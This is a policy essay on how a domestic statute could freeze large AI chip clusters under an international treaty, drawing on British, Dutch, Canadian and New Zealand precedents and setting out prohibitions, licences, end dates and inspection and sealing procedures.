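Parliament passed the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, a disarmament treaty, in Britain. The Act works in stages, through orders that bind private holders.

At the first stage, the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) needs only grounds to suspect that an object is a chemical weapon. The minister may then serve a notice on whoever appears to possess it and on anyone whose interest the notice would materially affect. The notice must describe the object, state where it is and explain the suspicion. It also invites people to argue that the object is not a chemical weapon and forbids the holder to give up possession before a stated date.

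The second stage requires reasonable cause to believe that the object is a weapon. Officials may enter the premises if the occupier consents, if the public has access, or if a magistrate issues a warrant. They can make the object safe and take it away. If removal is not reasonably practicable, they may instead fix a notice on or near it warning people not to move or interfere with it before a certain date. This would be a good rule for chip sites, where a government may have the legal right to remove 800 GPUs long before it has trucks to move them or a building to store them in.

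The decision to destroy an object comes last, and the act divides the time for it into two six-month periods. During the first, the minister must notify the former holder and other interested people of any proposal to destroy the object. The minister may decide to destroy it only during the second, after considering their objections. If a removed object is still intact when the year ends, the minister must return it to the person who had it. The act has no matching duty for objects that officials left on site under a warning, presumably because the holder still has them.

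The rule for equipment that may be a chemical weapons production facility is a closer model for a chip standstill than the rule for weapons. Under section 12 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the notice must tell the holder not to "relinquish possession of, or alter or use, the equipment" before a stated date. A strict chip standstill would need a ban on use, which the rule for weapons lacks. The ban on alteration would stop a holder from pulling GPUs out of their servers or changing the cabling to make a cluster look smaller.

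Under the phrase "relinquish possession", however, a company could probably comply with the notice yet defeat its purpose by moving its servers to another of its own warehouses, because it would still possess them. It might also sell the legal title and keep the hardware. The pesticide statute avoids both problems by barring sale and removal separately. The British warning on the object also bars movement, but officials must first reach the site.

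Neither notice has a maximum length, since the minister chooses the date. The holder can make representations, but the act creates no special tribunal to hear them. The holder also bears most of the costs, and the government can recover from the holder what it spends on removal and destruction. A court can award compensation only to someone with an affected interest who lost money through the destruction and never received the required notice. It cannot award compensation if the state would have destroyed the object anyway.

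These terms are harsh because the act treats chemical weapons as contraband. Possessing one can carry a sentence of up to life in prison, so a holder has little claim to compensation for losing it. The act also keeps the convention's exclusion for permitted purposes. A chip statute would have to drop that exclusion, because most owners could honestly claim it.

The Chemical Weapons Act also requires the government to report to Parliament on how the act is operating, and this duty would transfer easily to a chip freeze. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) appeared in July. A freeze of a year or less would need more frequent reports.

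### The Dutch order against Nexperia

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, froze the assets of the chip company Nexperia. He issued the order under the Goods Availability Act, a supply law that no minister had invoked since it came into force in 1952. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Karremans believed that its chief executive was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company of his own.

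The act's original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), comes closer to a general standstill power than anything in the American or British statutes. A minister who judged it necessary to keep goods available in war or related emergencies could forbid moving them, altering their condition or changing how they were used without a written permit. "Goods" meant property of every kind. An order could address one holder or be general. The government would publish a general order in its gazette and, for physical goods, post it at the local town hall. An order also bound later holders, and the current holder had to tell any successor about it. The minister could also order proper maintenance, appoint inspectors and undo a breach at the offender's expense.

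Parliament has since amended the act. A written question in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, quotes the current test, which is whether action is necessary to keep goods available "in preparation for emergencies" (in translation), and asks which emergency the minister had in mind. If a Dutch government wanted to freeze AI chips, it would face a problem similar to the American one with the Defense Production Act. Stopping a holder from shipping chips abroad fits the purpose of keeping goods available, but ordering the holder to switch them off does not.

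The Nexperia order barred changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, business activities and personnel for one year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In practice it worked more like a veto. Karremans told parliament on October 14 that he could stop decisions that might harm the company's production capacity, knowledge or continuity, while ordinary production went on (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2025). He could also reverse decisions, and affected parties could object (Dutch government, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). He appointed supervisors on the day of the order (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen*, 2025).

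The trouble came from export controls, separate from the order, that China imposed on Nexperia's Chinese sites on October 4. Workers there cut, package and test much of what the company's European factories produce. *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026) cites Nexperia's Chinese arm as saying that one plant in Dongguan had handled about 70 per cent of the company's shipments. Customers ran short of chips and some stopped production. In a debate that December, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Beleid en keuzes van de minister van EZ omtrent Nexperia* (2025), opposition member Dassen complained that the decision had set all of European industry on fire.

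Karremans suspended the order on November 19, after 50 days. In a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs said that China appeared to be granting export licences again and that a suspension would help the talks. The minister also saw no sign that Nexperia was continuing the conduct that had alarmed him. He still required the company to tell him when it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites. A chip standstill could be relaxed similarly, by lifting the ban on use first and keeping the duty to report movements until the end.

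He could suspend the order partly because a court was restraining the company separately. Some of Nexperia's directors had gone to the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes over company management. The chamber suspended the chief executive, gave a temporary director the deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government had no part in that decision. In February 2026 the chamber ordered a formal investigation and kept its measures against Wingtech in place, according to Caixin's *Dutch Court Orders Probe Into Nexperia, Keeps Wingtech Frozen Out* (2026).

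Litigation has continued since the order ended. Wingtech is suing in China for 8 billion yuan, and a Chinese court has frozen stakes in five of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries worth about 2.14 billion yuan, according to Evertiq's *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026). Nexperia is suing Wingtech and others in the Netherlands for about $2 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). In November the Enterprise Chamber imposed further restrictions on Wingtech, backed by penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech intends to appeal and maintains that the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials are looking for investors, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

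The case does not settle who pays for such an order. The 1952 law requires the state to compensate holders of the goods for damage an order causes, and a commission sets the amount if the two sides cannot agree. The holder here would probably be Nexperia, not its shareholder, Wingtech. According to *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), in the state-run Chinese newspaper Global Times, Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, after a profit of 474 million a year earlier, and says it may bring a claim under an investment treaty. Its complaint is mainly about the court's measures and the halt in wafer supplies that followed, so the loss is a poor guide to what the minister's order cost by itself.

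A chip freeze under a treaty would be less exposed to this kind of retaliation, provided the other major powers had joined. A country that froze foreign-owned clusters alone or before its partners did could expect the owners' governments to respond, and the Dutch experience suggests they might do so within days.

### Canada's freeze on a class of guns

The Canadian cabinet banned about 1,500 models of what it called assault-style firearms on May 1, 2020, less than two weeks after a gunman killed 22 people in Nova Scotia. The Criminal Code lets the cabinet prohibit guns by regulation, without a vote in Parliament, unless the cabinet considers them reasonable for hunting or sport in Canada. The government added about 500 more models in December 2024 and March 2025.

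The finding in each case concerned the model. Officials did not have to suspect the owner of anything, and a farmer with a clean record was treated like everyone else. A treaty freeze would work the same way, covering the Ohio company's chips because of what they are and how many the company has.

Possessing a prohibited gun is a crime, so on the same day the cabinet issued a second order protecting existing owners from prosecution for a limited time. Under this amnesty, owners could keep the guns in storage, surrender them to the police, have them deactivated or export them lawfully. They generally could not fire the guns or sell them to another private owner. An exception let Indigenous people exercising hunting rights and others who hunted to feed their families keep using certain newly banned guns until they could get a replacement.

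The government meant the amnesty to last two years, until April 30, 2022, while it set up a scheme to buy the guns. The scheme was not ready, so the government extended the amnesty to October 2023, then October 2025, and then October 30, 2026. Owners who had expected to store their guns for two years faced storing them for six and a half. That last date has now passed, so anyone using Canada as a model would need to confirm the current deadline.

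Gun owners challenged the ban, arguing among other things that the cabinet had exceeded its powers. The Federal Court rejected their case in 2023, and the Federal Court of Appeal did the same in 2025. The owners then turned to the Supreme Court of Canada. Those cases concerned the regulation as a whole. The freeze gave individual owners no quick way to argue that a particular gun should not be on the list, though a list of named models leaves less room for that argument anyway.

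Compensation came late and in stages. Businesses could start handing in stock at the end of 2024, and the government tested collection from individuals in a small pilot in Nova Scotia in autumn 2025. Individual owners across the country could declare their guns and ask for payment between January 19 and March 31, 2026. The government had budgeted for about 136,000 guns and warned that a declaration did not guarantee payment. Payment covered the gun but not the years in which the owner could not use it.

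The number of guns owners declared by March and the number the authorities then collected are probably the best evidence on whether people come forward after a long freeze. A drafter should get both totals from Public Safety Canada, which is responsible for the scheme, and compare them with the 136,000. The comparison would still be rough, because the 136,000 was a budget assumption and nobody knows exactly how many banned guns Canadians own.

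The uncertainty arose because Canada froze the guns almost six years before it asked individuals to declare them. Parliament had abolished the federal register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so when the ban began the government had records of some of the newly prohibited guns but not of many others. A chip treaty would require declarations first, giving inspectors a list to check before owners have had years to lose or hide chips.

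### Which features transfer to chips

The table compares the five models. The Dutch row combines the terms of the Nexperia order with the 1952 rule on compensation.

| Model | Who orders it, on what finding | What it bars | Duration | Challenge | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide order | EPA head; suspected violation, or registration suspended or cancelled | Sale, use and removal | No limit in the section | No procedure in the section; probably federal court | Mostly the holder |
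| US detention of food and devices | FDA inspector with senior approval; reason to believe goods are adulterated or misbranded | Movement | 20 days, at most 30 | Appeal decided in five days; food orders lapse if late | Holder |
| UK Chemical Weapons Act | Minister; grounds to suspect a weapon or production equipment | Giving up possession; for equipment, also alteration and use | Until a date in the notice; a year to decide on destruction | Representations and written objections | Holder, with narrow exceptions |
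| Dutch order on Nexperia | Minister; necessity for keeping goods available | Changes to assets, know-how, business and staff; normal production continues | One year; suspended after 50 days | Objection to the order | State compensates holders under the 1952 text |
| Canadian gun ban | Cabinet; model is on the prohibited list | Most use and sale | Ban permanent; amnesty extended three times | Court challenge to the regulation | Owner at first; later payment for the gun only |

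A chip statute should follow Canada on the finding it requires. An official who had to show reason to believe that the Ohio company was planning something illegal would have no case, and would have to try again for every other holder. The statute could instead freeze any cluster above the treaty's threshold, and the company's own declaration would supply most of the facts. The remaining disputes would be fairly narrow, such as whether two server rooms count as one cluster or whether a tenant's machines belong in the total. An agency could decide many of these within a week or two, so the FDA's fast appeal is worth keeping, though its automatic lapse is not.

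The prohibition could combine three of the texts. The pesticide statute covers sale, use and removal, and its phrase about anyone who owns, controls or has custody of the goods would include a data-centre operator running someone else's servers. The British rule on equipment also covers alteration. The Dutch act adds a duty to warn a successor, which would matter if a lender repossessed a cluster or a bankruptcy court sold the company that held it. Both the pesticide and Dutch texts let officials permit exceptions, so a hospital's software could keep running without an amendment to the statute.

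Rules on who bears the loss are the hardest to carry over. The pesticide, food and weapons laws leave most of the loss with the holder, on the assumption that the goods are dangerous or unlawful or that the holder has probably broken a rule. That reasoning does not fit a company that bought legal hardware and reported it honestly. The Dutch and Canadian arrangements are closer to that company's situation, but Canada's offer to pay only for the gun would be a much worse deal for chip owners. The owner of a rifle kept in a safe loses some enjoyment and resale value, but the owner of an idle server also loses the income it would have earned, while newer models reduce its value.

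Canada's amnesty is also a warning that end dates may be extended. Ministers had a strong reason to extend it, because every remaining owner would have become liable to prosecution if it had expired before the buyback was ready. The expiry of a chip standstill would have the opposite effect, freeing holders to sell or run everything they had declared. If the monitored facilities were not ready by then, officials would want an extension just as badly, and the owners would still be waiting. The British act handles this better than the others, at least for objects the state has removed, because a minister who has not decided to destroy an object within the year must return it.

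## Writing the prohibitions, exemptions and end date

A chip statute can take most of its verbs from the pesticide, weapons and supply laws, but the drafter still has to decide what each verb means for a rack of servers. These definitions matter because a freeze can last much longer than a prohibited training run. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 800 H100s reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations in about 14.6 days, so an owner barred only from selling or moving them could complete eight such runs during a 120-day order.

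### What the order freezes

An order that lists chips by serial number is easy to check, because an inspector can compare the labels with the list. But the government has no list until holders declare their chips, and under the draft's timetable a cluster of 800 chips might not be registered until Day 100. A freeze on whole clusters can start at once, because it applies to any set of chips above the threshold, whether or not they have been declared.

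The order can cover every cluster above the threshold from the day of publication, then attach to individual serial numbers as declarations arrive. A declared chip would then stay frozen even if someone carried it out of the building and left fewer than 16 chips behind.

Clusters are hard to define in rented space. Under the MIRI draft, three tenants with one eight-chip server each in the same building would together have a covered cluster. This is reasonable from an inspector's point of view, because someone could cable the servers together, but each tenant might honestly believe that the rules did not apply. Often only the landlord knows how many servers are in the building, so the landlord should be responsible for counting them.

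A domestic order should include a separate provision for networking equipment, covering the switches and high-speed cables between servers, which determine whether 800 chips can train as one machine. Scher and colleagues use a definition of "AI hardware" that includes networking gear, power supplies and cooling, but their rule on advance notice of transfers covers only AI chips. Freezing the cooling and power equipment would achieve little, and a ban on replacing a broken pump could ruin the chips.

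### Who must obey it

The pesticide statute's wording on holders would bind the owner, the landlord and a lender that has repossessed the servers. It might not bind a cloud customer, who never touches the hardware but could start a training run from another country. The order should therefore also bind anyone who can run work on the chips.

The owner, the landlord and the lender can defeat a freeze in different ways, so they need different duties. The owner can sell the chips. The landlord controls the doors, the loading dock and the electricity, and should have to refuse to let the servers out, even if the owner has stopped paying rent. A lender should keep its existing lien but need a licence to enforce it.

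An honest holder is most likely to lose control of frozen chips through insolvency. US bankruptcy law halts most actions against a debtor's property but generally lets regulators keep enforcing safety rules, so a standstill order would probably stay in force after a bankruptcy filing. The statute should explicitly make the order binding on the insolvency administrator and anyone who buys the chips from them. Otherwise, a buyer could argue that a court-approved sale had cancelled the order.

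### Three levels of freeze

**Transfer freeze.** The mildest version of the order bars selling or moving the chips. The holder can keep running them and earning from them, but loses the chance to sell before newer models lower their price. When the government comes to remove the chips, it should find them at their declared locations.

This level does not restrict training. It might be enough for a university's 24 chips, which are too slow to reach 10²⁴ operations in 120 days. But even those chips could reach 10²³ operations in about 49 days, which is the lower limit for further training of existing models.

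The next level, a **limited-use freeze**, lets the holder run existing models but not train any. This rule is easy to write, but an inspector in the hall can't see whether the servers are training models or running them. The government would therefore want a physical limit as well, and the most promising one is on the connections between chips.

Training sends far more data between groups of chips than answering users does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, running on groups of 128 H100s. In ordinary training, each group had to send about 131 gigabytes a second to the others and receive as much. Answering text requests took about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

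They then allowed for a developer who cheats by compressing the data a hundredfold and exchanging it a hundred times less often, which would cut the requirement to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart set their example limit another hundred times lower, at 125 kilobytes a second, which would leave just enough for text. They stress that these figures are illustrative, and the report is two years old.

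Groups of 128 chips would be too large for a 120-day freeze under the MIRI draft. One group, cut off from all the others, could still reach 10²⁴ operations in 91 days. A single eight-chip server would need four years to reach 10²⁴, and 146 days to reach even the 10²³ limit. The order should therefore isolate every server. The data limit would also have to be lower, because a smaller group of chips needs less data for either kind of work.

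Isolation can start with unplugging the cables between servers. Scher and Thiergart think this would work but may not be a good long-term solution, which matters less for a four-month order. Any ordinary connection left for users then needs a cap, and inspectors need access to the hall to check that nobody has plugged the cables back in or hidden a wireless link.

The holder would keep some of its business. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which is too little for Llama 3.1 405B in its 16-bit form (about 810 gigabytes) but enough for an 8-bit version. Larger models might not fit on one server, and image and video services could exceed the data limit. Loading a new model through the capped connection would be impractical, because Scher and Thiergart calculate that the full Llama model would take about 75 days. They propose an occasional high-speed window, perhaps every 48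 hours, which an inspector could supervise.

The main threat to a limited-use freeze is training that needs little communication. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, with results on standard tests matching those from training in a single data centre. The MIRI draft uses a figure of 25 gigabits a second in its definition of a cluster, but a cap at that speed would still allow this method. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit at least 2,000 times lower than the speed of the links in that experiment. But if servers rarely need to exchange updates, a technician might carry the updates between them on a drive, so the order should also control storage devices.

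The holder could also use the frozen servers to generate training data and then do the training elsewhere, which no cap on connections would prevent. Scher and Thiergart note that developers could come to use most of their computing to run a model that generates training data, and only a small part for the training itself.

Under a **full shutdown**, the strictest level, the holder powers down the chips and officials seal them. The MIRI draft requires this wherever inspectors cannot otherwise be confident about what the chips are doing. A shutdown stops all use, including training, and a hall with its chips off is much easier to check than a busy one. Someone could still steal the chips or restart them secretly, and undeclared chips would be unaffected. The holder loses all income from the cluster while still owing rent and loan payments, and its customers immediately lose their service.

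A limited-use freeze looks like the best default for a cluster of 800 chips. Training should stop on publication, and the holder should have 24 hours to disconnect the servers. Even if the holder cheated and trained for all 24 hours, the cluster would perform about 7 × 10²² operations, which is under the lower limit. A holder who missed the deadline would have to shut the cluster down. A site with 10,000 chips would reach the lower limit in less than three hours, so very large sites should power down any hardware they use for training until inspectors have seen that the links are cut.

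### Defining the barred acts

A company could evade an order written in ordinary words by keeping a chip but giving someone else the benefit of it. The definitions below would suit a limited-use freeze. A transfer freeze needs the first five.

| Act | Definition | Evasion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Passing ownership, or agreeing to pass it later, even if the chips stay put | Selling the title and keeping the hardware in place for the buyer |
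| Lease | Giving anyone a new or longer right to possess the chips | A "rental" that lasts for the chips' working life |
| Pledge | Creating a new lien or enforcing an old one | A loan that the owner intends to default on |
| Relocation | Taking a chip out of the room named in the declaration | A move to another of the owner's warehouses |
| Disassembly | Taking a chip out of its server or a server out of its rack | Splitting a cluster, or swapping dead chips for working ones |
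| New network link | Connecting servers to each other, or speeding up any existing connection | Rebuilding the cluster after an inspector leaves |
| New remote access | Admitting a user who had no account at publication, or giving an old user more capacity | Selling the use of the chips in place of the chips |
| Operation | Running anything except models already on the servers at publication | Training, including small runs that add up |

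The last definition is stricter than the treaty, which allows training below 10²² operations without approval. An 800-chip cluster can perform that many operations in three and a half hours, and an inspector would struggle to tell a permitted run from the first few hours of a prohibited one. The stricter definition also restricts harmless work, such as a bank retraining its fraud detector every week, but a holder with a good case could apply for a licence.

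Selling the company that owns the chips is a harder case. The sale changes who controls the chips without transferring title to them, but a ban would block the sale of an entire business to protect one of its assets. A duty to notify the agency before the deal closes is probably enough, since the order would also bind the new managers.

The drafter must also decide what happens to contracts signed before the freeze. If the owner sold 200 chips on Monday for delivery on Friday and the standstill order was issued on Wednesday, the delivery should not go ahead. The statute should suspend the contract and protect both sides from claims for late performance. Without that protection, the seller would have to choose between breaking the order and paying damages.

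### Licences

The order should grant everyone the most frequently needed exceptions in advance, as general licences. Otherwise the agency would have to process too many applications for routine work such as changing fans. Other exceptions depend on the facts of the case and should require an individual application.

*Repair* belongs in the first group if it is done inside the hall. The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working ones and generally forbids salvaging parts, so a technician who replaced a failed H100 would have to keep the old one on site, and the hall's recorded total would rise to 801 chips. Returning a chip to the manufacturer under warranty would need an individual licence, because someone could remove a working chip from the building by labelling it faulty.

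*Fire and flood* leave no time to apply for permission to move chips. Scher and colleagues would let people carry out emergency transfers first and report them as soon as practicable. The treaty agency would then check that the move took place as described. A domestic order should set a fixed number of hours for the report. It could also require each holder to name a refuge site in the declaration, so that inspectors know where to look. Some holders might still exaggerate a leak as an excuse to move chips, but the serial numbers would have to match at the destination.

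*Hospitals and other critical services* should keep running through a limited-use freeze without a licence if their models are already on the servers and need little data. They would need a licence if they depended on high-speed connections, as software that reads medical scans might, or if the order shut down the whole site. The treaty lets the agency approve larger training runs for medical technology, but a hospital in the first week of a freeze mainly needs to keep its existing software running.

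Canada's handgun freeze of October 2022, which was separate from its rifle ban, stopped most individuals from acquiring handguns but let them keep and use the ones they had. It exempted people training for Olympic and Paralympic shooting events. According to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending Certain Regulations Made Under the Firearms Act* (2022), such a buyer needs a letter from a sport's governing body that identifies the discipline and confirms that the particular gun is necessary for it. A hospital could supply a similar letter naming the software and the number of servers it needs, which would make it harder for a cloud company to keep 800 chips running for a hospital that uses eight.

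The last common case is the *distressed sale*. A firm that cannot pay its debts may have no valuable assets besides its chips, and a total ban on selling them could push it into bankruptcy. The agency could license a sale to a buyer from an approved list, such as the operator of a monitored facility. The buyer would own the chips, but they would stay in the hall, still frozen. The price would probably be low because few buyers would be eligible.

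### When the freeze begins

If people learn of a freeze before it binds them, many will try to trade first. Canada's handgun rule was public for almost five months before it took effect. The government put it before Parliament on May 30, 2022, and by law had to wait at least 30 sitting days. Customers were calling a gun shop in Lethbridge, Alberta, within minutes of the announcement, according to CTV News' *Never seen this kind of rush*.

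According to the Canada Gazette, the authorities received 246,058 requests to transfer registered handguns between May 23 and September 27. Transfers to individuals usually numbered about 48,000 a year. The requests came in at roughly 15 times that rate, though the first figure counts requests and includes trades between businesses and museums. When the freeze took effect on October 21, officials kept processing requests already in the queue, so buyers who had rushed could still get their guns.

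New Zealand avoided most of this delay in 2019. On March 15 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch and killed 51 people. Six days later the government announced a ban on most semi-automatic weapons, and an interim order took effect at 3 p.m. the same day. The government acted this quickly to prevent stockpiling, according to *NZ bans military style semi-automatics and assault rifles* (New Zealand Government, 2019).

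The order moved many ordinary semi-automatics into New Zealand's existing category of "military style" weapons, which only people with a special endorsement on their licence could own. Only 7,500 of the country's 245,000 firearms licences had the endorsement, so the legal market for these guns shrank by about 97 per cent in one afternoon.

Owners without the endorsement now held guns that could normally bring them up to three years in prison or a NZ$4,000 fine. The government gave them a transitional period to hand the guns in, arrange for the police to collect them, or pass them to someone with the endorsement and a permit. New Zealand Legislation's *Arms Amendment Regulations 2019* (2019), which took effect at the same hour, protected guns that owners surrendered or lawfully sold, and gave dealers until April 8 to correct their records.

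Public debate came after the interim order. The government introduced the full bill on April 1, a parliamentary committee considered more than 13,000 submissions, and the permanent ban took effect on April 12, according to the Firearms Safety Authority's *2019 firearms law changes*. The order had lasted 22 days. Detailed buy-back rules followed in June.

There are no figures on how many sales the order prevented, and buyers had some warning in the days after the attack. New Zealand didn't know how many of the guns existed. The NZ Herald reported that police had collected or modified 61,332 of them by February 2020, but that the Auditor-General could not judge how effective the scheme had been without knowing how many remained.

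A chip order should copy New Zealand's same-day start, but this would be harder for two reasons. New Zealand's ministers already had the power to add guns to an existing category, while American officials would need Congress to pass a standing power beforehand and would then impose the freeze through a later order. Governments also negotiate treaties over months, often in public, so chip owners would have warning of the freeze however quickly the final order appeared.

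The statute could reduce the rush to sell or move chips before the freeze by covering transfers made since the day the government signed the treaty. Anyone who had sold or moved covered chips since then would have to report where they went, and the freeze would apply to the chips in their new location. The earlier sale would remain legal, but a buyer would know that the chips were about to be frozen, which would remove much of the reason to hurry. This would not help with chips that had already left the country.

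Procedure could also cause delay, because the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule and invite comments. An agency can skip these steps if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" (Congressional Research Service, *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, 2025). The usual 30-day wait before a rule takes effect has a similar exception. According to Seidenfeld's *Rethinking the Good Cause Exception to Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2024), the exception to notice and comment was traditionally narrow, covering unforeseen emergencies and rules that advance notice would undermine.

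The other ground fits a freeze well, though a freeze under a treaty that took a year to negotiate is not an unforeseen emergency. In *DeRieux v. Five Smiths*, ticket buyers sued the Atlanta Falcons football team over the prices it charged during the national price freeze of 1971. The court accepted that the government had good cause to impose the freeze without notice, because sellers would have rushed to raise prices before it took effect. Congress could still spare the agency a lawsuit by stating in the statute that a standstill order binds everyone on publication.

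### Penalties

The civil penalty should apply to each chip, because clusters vary too much in size for a flat fine to work. It should be several times the chip's market price. At MIRI's 2025 price, an H100 costs about $31,000, and a smuggler's customer may pay more. People who knowingly sell or hide frozen chips should also face prison, as people who knowingly break sanctions and export laws do, and the managers who instructed them should be liable along with the company.

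A company that trains a model in breach of the order might willingly pay a large fine if it could keep the model, so courts need the power to order every copy deleted. Such an order is only useful if officials act before someone copies the model abroad, which is a reason to rely mainly on keeping the cables unplugged.

Honest mistakes need different treatment. A technician who moves a server to the wrong room and reports it the next morning has done little harm, and a heavy penalty would encourage others to hide their mistakes. The statute could waive the fine if the holder reports the breach within a day and all the chips are accounted for.

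### The end date

The price freeze in *DeRieux v. Five Smiths* ran for 90 days, from August 15 to November 13. A chip order could run for 120 days, matching the treaty's deadline for consolidation. The period should start for every holder when the order is published. If each holder's 120 days began with its own declaration, a company that declared its chips on Day 100 would have them frozen until Day 220.

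The MIRI draft has a good model for renewal. Its Director-General can tighten certain limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. A domestic order could likewise expire unless the agency made a fresh finding about the particular cluster. The agency should have to show that the chips still pose the risk that justified the freeze, explain why it has not removed them, and name the facility and date for removal. A general statement that the programme is behind schedule should not be enough, though Canada extended its gun amnesty three times on roughly that basis.

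Officials will most want to delete the automatic release clause, because release would again leave a cluster of 800 chips two weeks from the treaty's limit. But without the clause, the agency has little reason to hurry, and a temporary order can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

The risk is smaller if the ordinary treaty rules apply to the holder after release. The chips would stay on the register, inspectors could keep visiting, and the treaty's rules on transfers and large training runs would still apply. The agency could also stagger the end dates of any renewals and schedule the largest clusters for removal first, so that a delay at one facility did not release everything at once.

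### An example: 800 chips in a rented hall

Suppose the Ohio company kept its 800 H100s in a hall that it rented from a data-centre landlord. They fill 100 eight-chip servers. A bank has a lien on them, and the company rents out part of the capacity to cloud customers, including a hospital group. Ten clauses could freeze the cluster for 120 days:

1. This order takes effect on publication. It covers the 800 chips in the hall, the equipment that links them, and any AI chip that later enters the hall.
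2. It binds the owner, the landlord, the bank, every customer who can use the chips, and anyone who takes over from them, including an insolvency administrator.
3. Without a licence, none of them may sell, lease, pledge, relocate or disassemble the chips, add a network link or admit a new user.
4. All training stops on publication. Within 24 hours the owner must disconnect the servers from one another and limit their outside connections to the speed that the agency sets.
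5. The owner may then run only models that were on the servers at publication. If the owner misses the deadline in clause 4, the landlord must cut power to the servers.
6. The owner may replace a failed chip inside the hall but must keep the old one there and report both serial numbers within a day.
7. Anyone may move the chips to save them from fire, flood or similar danger. They must report the move within six hours and return the chips when the agency directs.
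8. The agency may license faster connections for a critical service, or a sale to an approved buyer. After a sale, the chips stay in the hall and this order binds the buyer.
9. This order ends 120 days after publication. The agency may renew it once, for up to 60 days, if it finds that these chips still pose a risk, explains the delay, and names the place and date of removal.
10. If the agency has not removed the chips when the order ends, clauses 3 to 5 stop applying without any further decision. The treaty's ordinary rules continue.

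If the order appeared nine days into a training run, the company would already have used about 6 × 10²³ operations and would reach the prohibited level in less than six more days. A transfer freeze alone would let it finish the run, but clause 4 requires it to stop training that same afternoon and disconnect the cables by the next afternoon. The partly trained model would still be on the servers, so the agency should read clause 5 as covering only finished models. It would be better still for the drafter to add the word "finished" to the clause.

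The company would lose the customers who rented its chips for training but could continue serving text models, one server at a time. If the hospital group's scan-reading software needed more data than the cap allows, the group would write to the agency and get a faster connection for, say, six servers. If a chip failed in the second month, a technician could replace it the same day.

Suppose the lost business makes the company miss a loan payment on Day 70. The bank can't collect the chips, but it can ask the agency to license a sale. A cloud company with a monitored site buys the cluster at a discount and waits for the government to move it there. If the site still lacks space by Day 120, the agency must either publish a finding for these 800 chips with a removal date no later than Day 180 or let the new owner reconnect them.

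## Sealing the hardware and keeping records

A standstill order on the Ohio company's 800 chips is hard to enforce unless the agency can tell, weeks later, whether the same chips are still in the hall and whether anyone has reconnected them. Inspectors can record the chips' initial state in one visit. After that, the agency relies on seals, meters, the holder's records and further visits.

A recent smuggling case suggests that counting servers is not enough. Prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion of AI servers in 2024 and 2025 as a front for buyers in China, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. They say the defendants sent the real servers to China, then set out thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's auditors.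 The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

A broker named Ting-Wei Sun and an associate allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a later Commerce Department inspection. Sun has pleaded guilty, but Wally Liaw, who co-founded the manufacturer, Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*).

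### The first visit

In the Ohio company's hall, with its 100 eight-chip servers, inspectors could work in this order:

1. Match every server and chip to the declaration. The inspectors read the label, then start the server from their own drive and read the serial number stored in each chip.
2. Run a short calculation on all eight chips and time it. A replica can't do this, and a weaker chip with an H100's label would be too slow.
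3. Photograph the front and back of each rack, close enough to read the labels and follow the cables, but with customers' screens out of the picture.
4. Record which servers are on, the current on each circuit, and every network cable and its speed.
5. Fit the seals and photograph each one in place.
6. Log each seal's number beside the server, door or port that it closes, with the time and the names of the inspector and the employee who watched.
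7. Sign the record together with the holder and leave a copy. If a seal number doesn't match on Day 60, both sides can look up the original entry.
8. Return on dates the holder can't predict, check the seals and test some of the servers again.

The first two steps interrupt service, so the inspectors should do them one rack at a time. If the order requires a full shutdown, they need to finish both steps before the power goes off.

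The first visit should cover every server because sampling often misses small substitutions. If ten of the 100 servers were replicas, testing 20 at random would find at least one about 90 per cent of the time. If only one was a replica, the chance of finding it would be 20 per cent. Sampling makes more sense on return visits, when the inspectors also have seals to check. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any covered cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, which would make surprise visits practical.

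### What a seal can prove

A tamper-evident seal is a closure that should be impossible to open and close again without leaving a trace. Anyone with wire cutters can remove most seals in seconds, so a seal does little to keep people out. When the inspector returns, they check that the original seal is still in place and that nobody has opened it.

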